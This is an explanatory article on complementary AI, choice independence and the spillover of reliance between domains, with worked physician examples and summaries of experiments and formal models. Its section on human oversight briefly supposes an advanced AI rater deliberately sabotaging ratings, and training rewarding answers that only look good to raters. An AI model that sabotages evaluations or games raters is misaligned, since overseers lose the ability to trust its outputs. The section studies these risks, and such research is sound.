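# Complementary AI for people's weaker domains, and whether its benefit depends on judging each domain separately

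## What is complementary AI, and what does it mean to judge each domain separately?

Complementary AI is AI that is most accurate at the tasks its users do badly, possibly by giving up accuracy at the tasks they do well. The idea comes from ordinary teamwork, where a group gains most from a member who knows what the others do not. To benefit, people have to follow the system where they are weak and rely on their own judgement where they are strong, which seems to require judging the system separately in each domain. Researchers in human-computer interaction call this requirement choice independence, a term from decision theory.

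### Domains, and two kinds of aid

A domain is a kind of task on which a person and an AI each have their own level of accuracy. A person does well unaided in her strong domain and badly in her weak one. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) calls the first the human expertise domain and the second the complementary expertise domain. It gives the example of a physician whose diagnostic aid provides useful information about common illnesses, such as allergies or the flu, but is less reliable for rare conditions, among which the paper names epilepsy.

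Whether that aid counts as complementary depends on the physician. A general practitioner recognises flu easily and seldom sees a seizure, so common illnesses are her strong domain. For her the aid is a substitute AI, meaning one that is accurate in the user's strong domain and prone to err in the weak one. It may still be worth using if it diagnoses flu more accurately than she does. A neurologist who treats epilepsy every week but seldom sees allergies could find the same aid complementary. Erlei and colleagues mention the physician when explaining complementary AI, but later list physicians who diagnose mainstream illnesses as a real-life case of substitute AI, which fits a general practitioner better.

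An aid that complemented the general practitioner would have the opposite profile, strong on rare illnesses and weaker on common ones. The invented figures below compare the two in a practice where half the patients have common illnesses and half have rare ones. The last two rows give the team accuracy, which is the accuracy of the final decisions that the person and AI reach together.

| Who decides | Common illnesses | Rare illnesses | All patients |
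|---|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Substitute aid alone | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |
| Complementary aid alone | 80% | 85% | 82.5% |
| Substitute aid for common illnesses, physician for rare | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Physician for common illnesses, complementary aid for rare | 90% | 85% | 87.5% |

Both teams do better than either member alone, which is the usual test of complementarity. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, express this test as a requirement that the team's error on a set of cases be smaller than both the human's and the AI's. They add that the test is only relative, so a poor decision-maker and a poor AI can pass it and still perform poorly together.

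### Delegation, advice and reliance

A physician can delegate a case to an AI, letting its answer replace her own, or she can take the answer as advice and decide for herself. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) distinguish the two by who holds the authority to decide. Someone who accepts a line of code proposed by an editor has delegated, while someone who asks a chatbot for itinerary ideas and then edits or discards them has consulted it. A user who delegates a case without seeing the AI's answer can judge it only by the AI's past performance, whereas a user who sees the answer can at least consider whether it looks plausible.

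Reliance covers both, and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* gives it an exact form. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines the reliance level γ as

γ = Pr[ a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H ]

where a is the final decision, y^AI the AI's recommendation and y^H the person's own. In words, it is the probability that she goes with the AI when the two disagree. The condition is there because agreement gives no clue about whom she followed. If physician and aid disagree about 20 patients in 100, and she sides with the aid on 12 of them, her reliance is 12/20, or 0.6, whatever happened with the other 80.

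Reliance is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude. A person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out. Experiments on AI in several domains often measure both, and the two measures do not always match.

Appropriate reliance, in a definition that Raees and Papangelis take from earlier work, is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. This standard applies to each case, but someone who chooses by domain needs a coarser one, which is to follow the AI only in domains where it is more accurate than they are. In the example, a physician who hands every rare case to the complementary aid relies on it appropriately in the coarser sense, because the aid will get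 15 in 100 of those cases wrong and she would have got 40 wrong. By the case-by-case standard, accepting those 15 wrong answers is still over-reliance. Erlei and colleagues use "appropriate reliance" in the coarser sense, for delegation to a system that predicts better than the person does.

### What separate judgement asks of a user

The general practitioner's original aid is good at common illnesses and poor at rare ones, so the sensible policy is to use it for flu and not for epilepsy. Arriving at that policy is harder than stating it. She has to recognise which domain a patient belongs to, record how often the aid is right and wrong in each domain, and compare each record with an honest estimate of her own accuracy there. Before the diagnosis, she can only suspect whether an illness is common or rare. She may also see so few rare cases that for years she has little evidence of how well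 the aid handles them.

Choice independence is the assumption that people's reliance on an AI in one domain does not change with its performance in an unrelated domain. Erlei and colleagues state it for two unrelated tasks, A and B. Someone who would delegate A to an AI that predicts well on both tasks should still delegate A to an AI that predicts well on A but badly on B. So if the diagnostic aid repeatedly misses epilepsy, the physician still has no reason to stop using it for flu. Erlei and colleagues also describe a faulty inference that violates this assumption. A model may do badly on hereditary diseases because little data on them exists, and a user who notices this may conclude that "the model is bad at diagnosing diseases".

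The assumption requires a user to judge A and B separately only if they are "unrelated", meaning that the AI's performance on B carries no information about its performance on A. If the same fault made the AI miss both the epilepsy cases and some flu cases, the physician would be right to treat the missed epilepsy cases as a warning that it may miss flu too.

Choice independence is also a weaker condition than appropriate reliance. A physician who never uses the aid satisfies it, and so does one who always follows the aid, since neither lets its performance in one domain change what she does in the other. Choice independence rules out spillover, which is a change in reliance or belief in one domain caused by the AI's performance in another. For example, the aid's misses on epilepsy might make the physician use it less for flu, or they might make her use it more, perhaps because flu now looks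 like its strength. The second pattern is called a contrast effect. Both kinds of spillover occurred in the 2024 experiment.

With complementary AI, the spillover to worry about starts in the user's strong domain. The general practitioner sees the complementary aid make mistakes on flu, the errors she is best able to catch. If she still gives it her rare cases, the team reaches the 87.5% in the table. If the flu mistakes lead her to stop using the aid altogether, she is back at 75% and gets no benefit from its skill with rare illnesses.

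### Complementarity within one task and between tasks

Most research on human-AI complementarity concerns a single task. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) explain the principle in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* with 25 cases of one decision task. The AI gets 13 cases wrong and the human gets 15 wrong, but they are both wrong on only 5. A team that always chose the right answer when either member had it would miss only those 5, which is 8 fewer than the AI misses alone. To achieve this, the person has to know when to side with the AI in each case, which she can't work out from a general opinion of how good the AI is at the task.

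Other work makes finer divisions within a single task. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of collaboration: routing, in which each case goes to either the human or the model, and communication, in which both contribute to the same case. The experiments in *You Complete Me* varied an AI assistant's expertise from a complete overlap with the participant's to a perfect complement, but the task was always to identify objects.

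In complementarity between tasks, the user decides which kinds of work to give the AI and which to keep, much as colleagues divide up a project. Such a division can work where people and AI fail at different things. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared one model, GPT-5-mini, with human participants and found that their errors differed systematically across types of task, most of all in detecting deception.

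The physician example is close to the border between the two forms, because flu and epilepsy are both matters of diagnosis. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) give a clearer example in *Mind the Gap!*. A bilingual journalist finds that a writing assistant struggles with Spanish idioms and cultural references, so its Spanish drafts need heavy editing. They argue that a rational writer would use it selectively in Spanish and keep using it fully in English. The journalist always knows which language she is writing in, so sorting the work into domains takes no effort, and any spillover must come from how she judges the assistant.

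The question of separate judgement arises most clearly between tasks. Within one task, an AI's earlier errors are evidence about the next case, so a user has reason to think less of the AI after a few of them. If two tasks are unrelated, it is a mistake to think less of the AI on one because of its errors on the other.

### From gauges to general-purpose assistants

Engineers asked an older form of this question about machines with several automated parts. If one part fails, does the operator lose trust in that part or in the whole system? *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) traces the research to the early 1990s, when John Lee and Neville Moray had people supervise a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems. They found that trust in one subsystem could change without affecting trust in the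 others. Later studies mostly found the reverse. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 participants monitored two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. The participants merged their experience of both aids into one impression of the system instead of rating each aid separately.

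Lopez and colleagues then tested the question in a simulated smart home, where 82 students set the lights in four rooms by hand or through a voice assistant. The automation worked perfectly in every room at first, then dropped to 60% reliability in one. When a single voice served all four rooms, the fault changed the students' stated trust in every room, but when each room had its own voice, trust fell only for the faulty one. Under both arrangements, students reduced their use of automation only in the faulty room, so the spillover did not extend to their behaviour, at least in a task where the worst outcome was bad lighting.

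In 2024 Erlei and colleagues put the question in its present form by adding the user's own uneven ability and treating separate judgement as a testable axiom of choice. People had to choose between themselves and the AI in a domain they were good at and in one they were not. The researchers call their study the first empirical exploration of choice independence in human-AI collaboration. That claim is fair for this framing, but the work on gauges and drones shows that the underlying worry is about thirty years old.

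General-purpose assistants have made this worry common. A gauge monitor does one job, and a car's cruise control and lane-keeping at least have different buttons, but a chatbot does everything through one text box and in one voice. That arrangement let trust spill over in the smart home. Rutgers University's *A year of what people ask AI* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from a panel of people in the United States between July 2025 and June 2026. The conversations fall into 28 subjects, and the largest, health, accounts for only one in ten. Individual users also bring ChatGPT a broader range of tasks the longer they use it, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

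People can carry trust from one of those tasks to another as easily as distrust. Biswas and colleagues open their 2026 paper with a student who lets an AI fix the grammar in an essay and then, without hesitation, trusts it to plan a trip to an unfamiliar city. Skill at correcting grammar is poor evidence that the AI knows when the city's museums are open. Companies tend to release an assistant in many languages at once even though its quality differs between them. In their 2025 paper, Biswas and colleagues suspect that this is partly because companies tacitly believe users will judge each language separately.

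## Why build AI for the tasks people do worst, and does the combination deliver?

An AI can improve a person's decision only when it is right and she would have been wrong. Its accuracy therefore helps most in the domains where its user makes the most mistakes. For the general practitioner in the earlier example, even a perfect AI could correct only 10 diagnoses per 100 common cases, but 40 per 100 rare ones.

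Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, express the possible gain with two quantities. The opportunity, Ω, is the probability that the person is right and the AI wrong. The risk, R, is the probability that the person is wrong and the AI right. A perfect referee, who picked a correct answer whenever either side had one, would reach an accuracy of

Pr(AI right) + Ω

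and would beat the better of the two by whichever is smaller, Ω or R. Suppose the AI is right and the person wrong in 30 cases out of 100, while the reverse happens in only 5. The AI is then the better of the two, and even a perfect referee could add only 5 points to its accuracy. A large joint gain requires each side to know a good deal that the other doesn't.

### Training a model for the team

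Developers usually train a model to be as accurate as possible on its own. In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) instead trained models to make the human and the model accurate as a team. Their software looks at each case first and decides whether to answer it or pay for a human's answer.

Developers conventionally build such a system by first training the model to minimise its error over all the training cases, as if no human were available. They then freeze the model and fit a query policy that decides which cases go to the human. The drawback is that training devotes as much of the model's limited capacity to cases the human will answer as to cases the model must answer itself.

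Wilder and colleagues trained the two parts together. Each training example contained a case x, its correct answer y and an answer h that a human had once given. For each case, the query policy produces a number q(x) between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the system should lean on the human. Training then blends the human's answer with the model's prediction m(x) and minimises

ℓ( y, q(x)·h + (1 − q(x))·m(x) ) + c·q(x)

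where ℓ is a standard measure of error and c is the cost of asking the human. Suppose q(x) is 0.95 for a certain kind of case because people handle it well. The model's prediction makes up only 5% of the blend, so a mistake by the model hardly raises the loss and training does little to correct it. If q(x) is 0.05, the prediction makes up 95% of the blend, and training works hard to get it right. Once in use, the system has to choose one or the other. It asks the human whenever q(x) exceeds 1 − q(x) multiplied by the model's confidence in its top answer.

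The researchers tested the method on recorded human answers in two fields. Volunteers had sorted images of galaxies into five classes, and pathologists working under time pressure had searched 127 slides of lymph node tissue for breast cancer that had spread. For the simplest models on the galaxy task, joint training cut the team's loss, meaning its errors plus a penalty for consulting a person, by between 21% and 73% compared with the two-step method. Larger networks gained about 9% on average on the galaxy task and around 2% or nothing on the slides. Where the errors fall matters more for a small model, because it can't be accurate everywhere and has to make larger trade-offs between cases. Joint training also helped more when a missed cancer counted twice as heavily as a false alarm.

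More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group that contained just 10% of the slides. The conventionally trained model got 29% of that group wrong, while the jointly trained model got none of it wrong. The jointly trained model made more mistakes on another group, where the pathologists were almost perfect, but the overall loss still fell by 2%.

This trade-off defines complementary AI, but Wilder and colleagues tested it under favourable conditions. Software chose whose answer to use, and the pathologists had given their answers beforehand, so they could not lose trust in the model after seeing it fail on an easy slide. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) later extended the approach from classifying cases to choosing a course of action, but it also used a routing model to choose between human and AI.

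### Matching an AI's errors to its user

*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) let people decide whether to follow an AI's recommendations. The study recruited 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and judging whether the blood is flowing or stalled. After a practice round, each player classified 40 clips alone, practised with an AI assistant, and then classified another 40 clips with its recommendations on screen.

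The assistant was simulated, so the researchers could fix its accuracy at 75% for everyone while varying the errors it made. One version was equally good at both kinds of vessel. A second recognised 95% of flowing vessels but only 55% of stalled ones, and a third recognised 55% of flowing vessels and 95% of stalled ones. Players working alone recognised 75% of flowing vessels and 57% of stalled ones, so the third version complemented them.

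Overall, the players' accuracy rose from 66% alone to 73% with help, and the type of assistant made no significant difference. It did make a difference among the 33 players of middling skill:

| Assistant | Middling players | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with help | Players who beat the assistant's 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good at both | 12 | 66% | 70% | 2 |
| Good at flowing vessels | 13 | 68% | 72% | 5 |
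| Good at stalled vessels (complementary) | 8 | 70% | 80% | 6 |

With help, the 16 weakest players improved from 51% to 67% but remained less accurate than the assistant alone, whichever version of it they used. The nine strongest scored 88% with or without help.

Eight people are too few to settle much, but the players' behaviour suggests why the complementary version worked. They accepted its wrong advice on 8% of clips, compared with 13% for the version that was good at flowing vessels. The complementary assistant's mistakes were mostly false claims that a flowing vessel had stalled, and players could often see for themselves that the blood was moving. They benefited even though 62% of those asked, whichever version they had used, thought their assistant erred equally on both kinds of vessel. Users who can inspect each case may not need to know where the AI is strong, unlike those who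 delegate cases without seeing them.

### When the AI repeats what the person already knows

Two equally accurate assistants can also differ in how much they tell their user that she doesn't already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this difference, in which the person and the AI each see some of the clues in a common pool. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. It is close to 1 if an AI and a radiologist study the same X-ray and little else, and close to 0 if the AI draws mainly on past records that the radiologist has never seen.

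The effect of the AI's advice is then the difference between two terms:

improvement = value of the AI's new information − loss from combining it badly with one's own

If someone combined her own opinion with the AI's perfectly, the second term would be zero, and advice could never make her judgments worse. Amin and colleagues assume that people instead show correlation neglect, which means they treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own when both come partly from the same evidence. For example, a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as independent confirmation counts the same X-ray twice, because both opinions come from it.

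A second positive diagnosis can greatly raise the probability of disease if it rests on separate evidence. In one example, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the physician and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them examines the patient, a positive verdict raises the probability of disease to 6.5%. If both do, using separate evidence, two positive verdicts raise it to 83%. Two such verdicts would probably justify treatment even if one would not.

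Depending on the overlap and the AI's capability, the model has three regimes. The advice may make the person worse than she would be alone, the pair may do best, or the AI may do best alone. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, worked out exact boundaries for yes-or-no decisions. Let τ_H and τ_A stand for the amount of evidence that the person and the AI have. If the person ignores the overlap completely and gives the AI's evidence full weight, the boundaries are:

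- The advice harms her if τ_A < (2λ − 1)·τ_H.
- The AI does best alone if τ_A > τ_H·(1 + √(1 + 8λ)) / 4λ.
- The pair does best between these two limits.

Converted into accuracy, the formulas give these results for a person who is right 75% of the time on her own:

| Overlap | Advice harms her if the AI's accuracy is | Pair does best if it is | AI does best alone if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | never | below 89% | above 89% |
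| 50% | never | below 80% | above 80% |
| 90% | below 73% | 73% to 76% | above 76% |

When there is little overlap, the person remains useful until the AI is far better than she is, but at 90% overlap the pair does best only within a range about three points wide.

A more capable AI doesn't necessarily overlap less with what people already know. Amin and colleagues show that an AI that improves by gathering more clues at random from the same sources picks up familiar and unfamiliar ones in roughly constant proportions. Kong and colleagues therefore suggest training AI to supply what people miss, which can raise the team's accuracy even if the AI's own accuracy stays the same. Wilder and colleagues had earlier given much the same advice from an engineering perspective. The model simplifies the person by treating her trust in the AI as a fixed number, so what she sees it do in one domain can't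 change how she uses it in another.

### What people and AI achieve together

The best-known evidence on human-AI teams predates most work on chatbots. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring. On average, teams did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone by 0.23.

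The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the team outperformed them by 0.46. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. They suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

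If so, complementary AI has a problem, because it is strongest where its user is weakest. She may still gain from it, since teams beat the unaided person by 0.74 in experiments where the AI was the stronger party. But she will tend to gain less than she would by letting the AI answer every question in that domain.

Handing over a whole domain would avoid this loss, but the meta-analysis contains almost no evidence about doing so. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. The results also varied widely between experiments. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the experiments predate the leading language models and often used simple classifiers, so the averages may not apply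 to current systems.

Kong and colleagues tested their model on data from ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker gave an answer and a confidence rating, consulted either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and then answered again. In the 2,199 pairs of answers that Kong and colleagues could use, workers were right 61.2% of the time before consulting the AI and 82.4% afterwards.

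That is a large improvement, but workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, while GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. Workers with Llama reached 79.5% and Llama alone scored 78.7%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Even GPT-4o, a 2024 model well behind today's best, was already more accurate alone than with these workers' help.

The workers' main mistake was trusting the AI too little. Kong and colleagues estimate that the workers gave its evidence a little over a quarter of the weight it deserved. The data couldn't show precisely how well workers allowed for overlap, but did rule out that they ignored it completely, as the formulas above assume. Overlap also differed by subject, from about 20% in mathematics to almost none in moral reasoning.

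When workers disagreed with GPT-4o, they ended up with its answer about 70% of the time. A simulated rule that weighed each worker's stated confidence against the model's record on each question would have chosen GPT-4o's answer 92% of the time, raising accuracy to 87.7%. With Llama, the weaker model, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers had. The workers could read Llama's specific answer and reasoning, which apparently helped them reject some of its mistakes.

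### Why people who oversee AI want this kind of help

AI safety researchers have their own reason to want complementary AI. Developers train and test models partly on human judgements of the models' output. If raters can't tell false statements from true ones, training may reward answers that merely look good. Judging output becomes harder as models produce longer and more specialised work, so raters need help with the material they judge badly.

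*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to keep people involved in the rating instead of leaving it to another AI. A team whose members have different weaknesses may be harder for a model to exploit during training. An advanced AI rater might also sabotage the ratings on purpose, and people have much more experience guarding against dishonest humans than dishonest machines. Finally, people are the source of information about what people value. A sufficiently good model might predict their considered judgements, but someone would still have to check that its predictions were right.

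Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists complementarity as one way to strengthen human raters, but warns that a persuasive explanation may lead a rater always to defer to the assistant. In ordinary use, a general practitioner can reasonably hand all her rare cases to a more accurate aid, but in oversight, a rater who hands over everything she finds difficult no longer provides an independent check.

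Jain and colleagues tested the idea on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini, which raters had to mark as accurate or inaccurate. An AI rater with a search engine was right on 87.7% of them, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters and 80.6% for a human majority vote. On the 280 sentences where the AI was less confident, however, it scored 60.5% and the human majority 71.3%. Giving people only those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its verdict. People improved on the AI's result here, despite being less accurate overall, because the AI's confidence could be used to identify the sentences where they could help.

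The result has proved hard to repeat on other material. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* put 1,886 questions to more than 420 online participants and to GPT-5-mini. The questions included graduate-level science, long documents and signs of deception. Excluding one set that the model answered almost perfectly, the model scored 68.9%, the human majority 49.9%, and the best way of combining their answers 69.3%. The experiment had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain this small, so there may be no real gain.

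Combining people with the model could gain little, since people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Those questions were also hard to find, because the model's confidence poorly predicted where people would do better, and in detecting deception it did not predict at all whether the model was right. The participants were members of the public, and specialists might have corrected more of the model's mistakes in science.

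Shi and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that experiment, then looked for tasks where people and AI could each contribute more. They collected 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous or whether a model is lying. Answers from 416 raters, combined by vote, were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so always choosing the right answer when either had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. The researchers chose question sets on which people and models both made mistakes, so these figures probably overstate the possible gain in work that models already do well.

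None of the practical methods came close to that. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even with the best routing rule for each, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. The raters' answers did contain information that a second AI's answers largely lacked, because people's errors coincided with a model's less often than Sonnet's errors coincided with Gemini's.

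Help from an AI reduced this advantage. Some raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification. On questions Sonnet got wrong, the human vote was right 36.7% of the time without this help and 20.6% with it. Other raters had help from Gemini, which divided each question into parts and usually filled in suggested answers. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount on questions Gemini got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because raters with help did better on questions the models got right. These comparisons are observational, so other differences between the conditions may account for part of the drop. The pattern still matters for oversight, because a human rater is most useful when the AI is wrong.

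Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that a team can outperform both its members only if one can recognise and correct the other's errors. In seven clinical case studies, they also found that a large advantage for the AI leads people to correct fewer of its mistakes, which they call a dominance trap.

### As AI overtakes people in more domains

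As AI improves, it leaves people fewer errors to correct. GPT-5-mini scored 98.3% on the set of factual questions that *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* left out of its combined results, so people could have added at most 1.7 points by correcting it. In the model of overlap, if the AI keeps improving while people combine its advice with their own knowledge as badly as before, it eventually does better alone than with them.

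The reason for training a model to be worse at what its users do well also weakens as models gain capacity. In the work by Wilder and colleagues, this trade-off helped most with small models that couldn't master the whole task. There is little need to sacrifice one domain when a model has enough capacity for both. Its profile may still be uneven, because training works better in some domains than in others. Margondai and colleagues describe this unevenness, arguing that AI has rapidly passed expert scores on well-defined tasks while people have kept a shrinking advantage in long projects and unfamiliar problems. A complementary profile may therefore arise by accident, and it may change with the next version of the model.

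People's abilities also change, so help designed for their weak spots has to change too. By a later round of Jain and colleagues' experiment, practice had raised individual raters' unaided accuracy from 75.1% to 82.7%. Using the AI's confidence to choose between human and AI answers still outperformed either alone. But the search results and quotations no longer helped, and one version of the assistant that also showed its reasoning, verdict and confidence made the raters less accurate.

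When AI becomes better than someone at a task in her everyday work, she would usually do best to follow its answer, and she benefits only to the extent that she does. When workers using GPT-4o disagreed with it, they kept their own answer or chose a third one about 30% of the time. Most of the simulated rule's 2.6-point gain came from making this less frequent.

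## Where does the case for complementary AI assume separate judgement?

The usual argument for complementary AI is that its extra accuracy in the user's weak domain helps her, while its errors in her strong domain do no harm because she can do that work herself. But those errors are harmless only if seeing them doesn't change how she uses the AI elsewhere. A simple model with two domains makes this assumption explicit and gives a figure for how far people can depart from it before the advantage disappears.

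### Team accuracy in two domains

Suppose that in a given domain a person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and she relies on the AI in a share r of cases. The team's accuracy there is

(1 − r)·h + r·a = h + r·(a − h)

The right-hand side takes her accuracy when working alone and adds the AI's advantage over her, in proportion to her reliance on it. If the AI is less accurate than she is, a − h is negative and relying on it lowers the result.

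The formula works for both the share of cases she delegates and how often she follows the AI when they disagree. It assumes that her choice of whom to follow is unrelated to who is right in each case. People who can inspect each case, like the Stall Catchers players, may choose better than the formula assumes.

The general practitioner from the earlier example is right about 90% of common illnesses and 60% of rare ones, and she sees equal numbers of each. She can have one of two new AI aids. The balanced AI is right about 85% of common illnesses and 80% of rare ones, while the complementary AI is right about 70% and 90%. With either aid, she diagnoses every common illness herself and relies on the AI for 80% of the rare ones.

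| Who decides | Common illnesses | Rare illnesses | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Balanced AI alone | 85% | 80% | 82.5% |
| Complementary AI alone | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Physician with balanced AI | 90% | 76% | 83% |
| Physician with complementary AI | 90% | 84% | 87% |

The complementary AI is the less accurate of the two on its own, but its team does better by 4 points. Its poor record on common illnesses doesn't affect the team's result, and wouldn't even if it got half of those cases wrong, because she never follows its advice on them.

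### What the argument assumes about reliance

The 4-point lead depends on two conditions. She must never rely on the AI for common illnesses, her strong domain. For rare illnesses, her weak domain, her reliance must be 80% with either AI, although she sees one of them fail on common illnesses twice as often as the other. Choice independence supplies the second condition, because it makes her reliance in the weak domain depend only on her accuracy and the AI's accuracy with rare illnesses. It doesn't supply the first, and if she let the complementary AI decide 30% of her common cases, she would lose 6 points there even without any spillover.

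Erlei and colleagues reason that if choice independence held, developers could largely ignore an AI's errors on tasks that people do themselves. The same assumption is often implicit in formal models of human-AI teams. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) divide a task into any number of "regimes" and use the same weighted average as above, with error rates in place of accuracy. They assume that the team's error in a regime depends only on the person's and the algorithm's error rates in that regime, which rules out spillover. They mention relaxing this assumption as possible future work, but expect that it would make the analysis much more complicated.

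Their results also explain why people have to rely on an algorithm more in some domains than in others. In one example, doctors grading the severity of a disease are off by 0.75 grades on average, while an algorithm is off by 0.5. Two doctors each give their own judgement half the weight on average. One gives her own judgement more weight where the algorithm is better and is off by 0.79 grades, which is worse than either the doctors or the algorithm alone. The other does the reverse and is off by 0.53. Donahue and colleagues prove that someone who gives the algorithm the same weight everywhere can never be more accurate than the better of the person and the algorithm alone.

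Their condition for beating both can be rearranged, in terms of accuracy, as

mean team accuracy = mean h + (mean r)·(mean a − mean h) + Cov(r, a − h)

The last term is the covariance between reliance and the AI's advantage, which is large when people rely on the AI most where its advantage is greatest. For the physician, the three terms are 75, 3 and 5 points with the balanced AI, and 75, 2 and 10 with the complementary AI. The complementary AI's lead therefore comes entirely from the covariance. If she relied on the AI equally for all illnesses, the balanced AI would be better at any level of reliance.

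Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, make the assumption case by case. In their model the AI states its confidence with every recommendation, and the user accepts the recommendation if that confidence is at least

a − λ/(1 + β)

where a is here the user's own accuracy, λ is the cost of solving the case herself and β is the penalty for a mistake, both measured against a reward of 1 for a correct decision. A perfectly accurate user with λ = 0.5 and β = 1 accepts anything the AI is at least 75% sure of. An error that the AI makes at 60% confidence costs nothing, because she ignores the recommendation.

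Bansal and colleagues assume a rational user who takes the AI's stated confidence as accurate, so she goes on trusting it however many errors she has seen. They give her the same accuracy on every case, which means she has no strong or weak domain, and the cases where the AI is unsure stand in for her strong domain. Training a model for this imagined user raised the team's expected payoff in most of their tests, but the payoff calculated from the model's actual right and wrong answers fell on all four real datasets. The practical gain is therefore doubtful even before real users are involved.

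A system that leaves the choice to software, like that of Wilder and colleagues, needs no assumption about reliance at all.

### How much spillover the argument can bear

Now let the AI's performance in one domain change reliance in the other. If Δr_W and Δr_S are the resulting changes in reliance in percentage points, the physician and the complementary AI reach

mean team accuracy = 87 + 0.15·Δr_W − 0.10·Δr_S

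Rare and common illnesses each make up half the cases, so the first coefficient is half the AI's 30-point advantage with rare illnesses, and the second is half its 20-point disadvantage with common ones. Under choice independence, both changes are zero.

| Spillover | Reliance, rare illnesses | Reliance, common illnesses | Mean team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0% | 87.0% |
| Errors on common illnesses put her off | 53% | 0% | 83.0% |
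| Success with rare illnesses draws her in | 80% | 40% | 83.0% |
| Both, to a smaller degree | 65% | 20% | 82.8% |
| Contrast effect | 90% | 0% | 88.5% |

The second row is the break-even point. With the balanced AI, the physician reaches 83%, so the complementary AI loses its lead if her reliance on it for rare illnesses falls from 80% to

80% × (80 − 60)/(90 − 60) ≈ 53%

The fraction compares the two AIs' advantages over her in the weak domain. The complementary AI stays ahead as long as it keeps more than two thirds of the reliance that the balanced AI would get. This margin is wide because the complementary AI is ten points more accurate with rare illnesses. If giving up accuracy on common illnesses had raised its accuracy on rare ones by only two points, to 82%, it would have to keep about 91% of that reliance.

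The AI's success in a person's weak domain can also do harm. A physician impressed by its diagnoses of rare diseases may start asking it about flu, where it is much worse than she is. Following the complementary AI in 20% of common cases would lower mean accuracy by 2 points, compared with half a point for the balanced AI.

The danger grows with the share of work in the strong domain. If nine out of ten patients had common illnesses, the complementary AI's lead would shrink to 0.8 points, and relying on it in fewer than 5% of common cases would eliminate that lead. For a specialist who mostly does work she is good at, this kind of spillover could matter more than lost reliance in the weak domain.

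The two kinds may also occur together. Someone who forms a single impression of an AI will tend to rely on it too little where it is good and too much where it is bad. In the table, a 15-point fall in one domain and a 20-point rise in the other are together enough to cancel the lead, although the argument could still hold with only one of these changes.

An AI's errors in a person's strong domain are harmless only if they don't change at all how much the person relies on it in other domains. Even if they do, a complementary AI can still be a better partner than a balanced one, as long as the change stays below a limit, which depends on the numbers involved.

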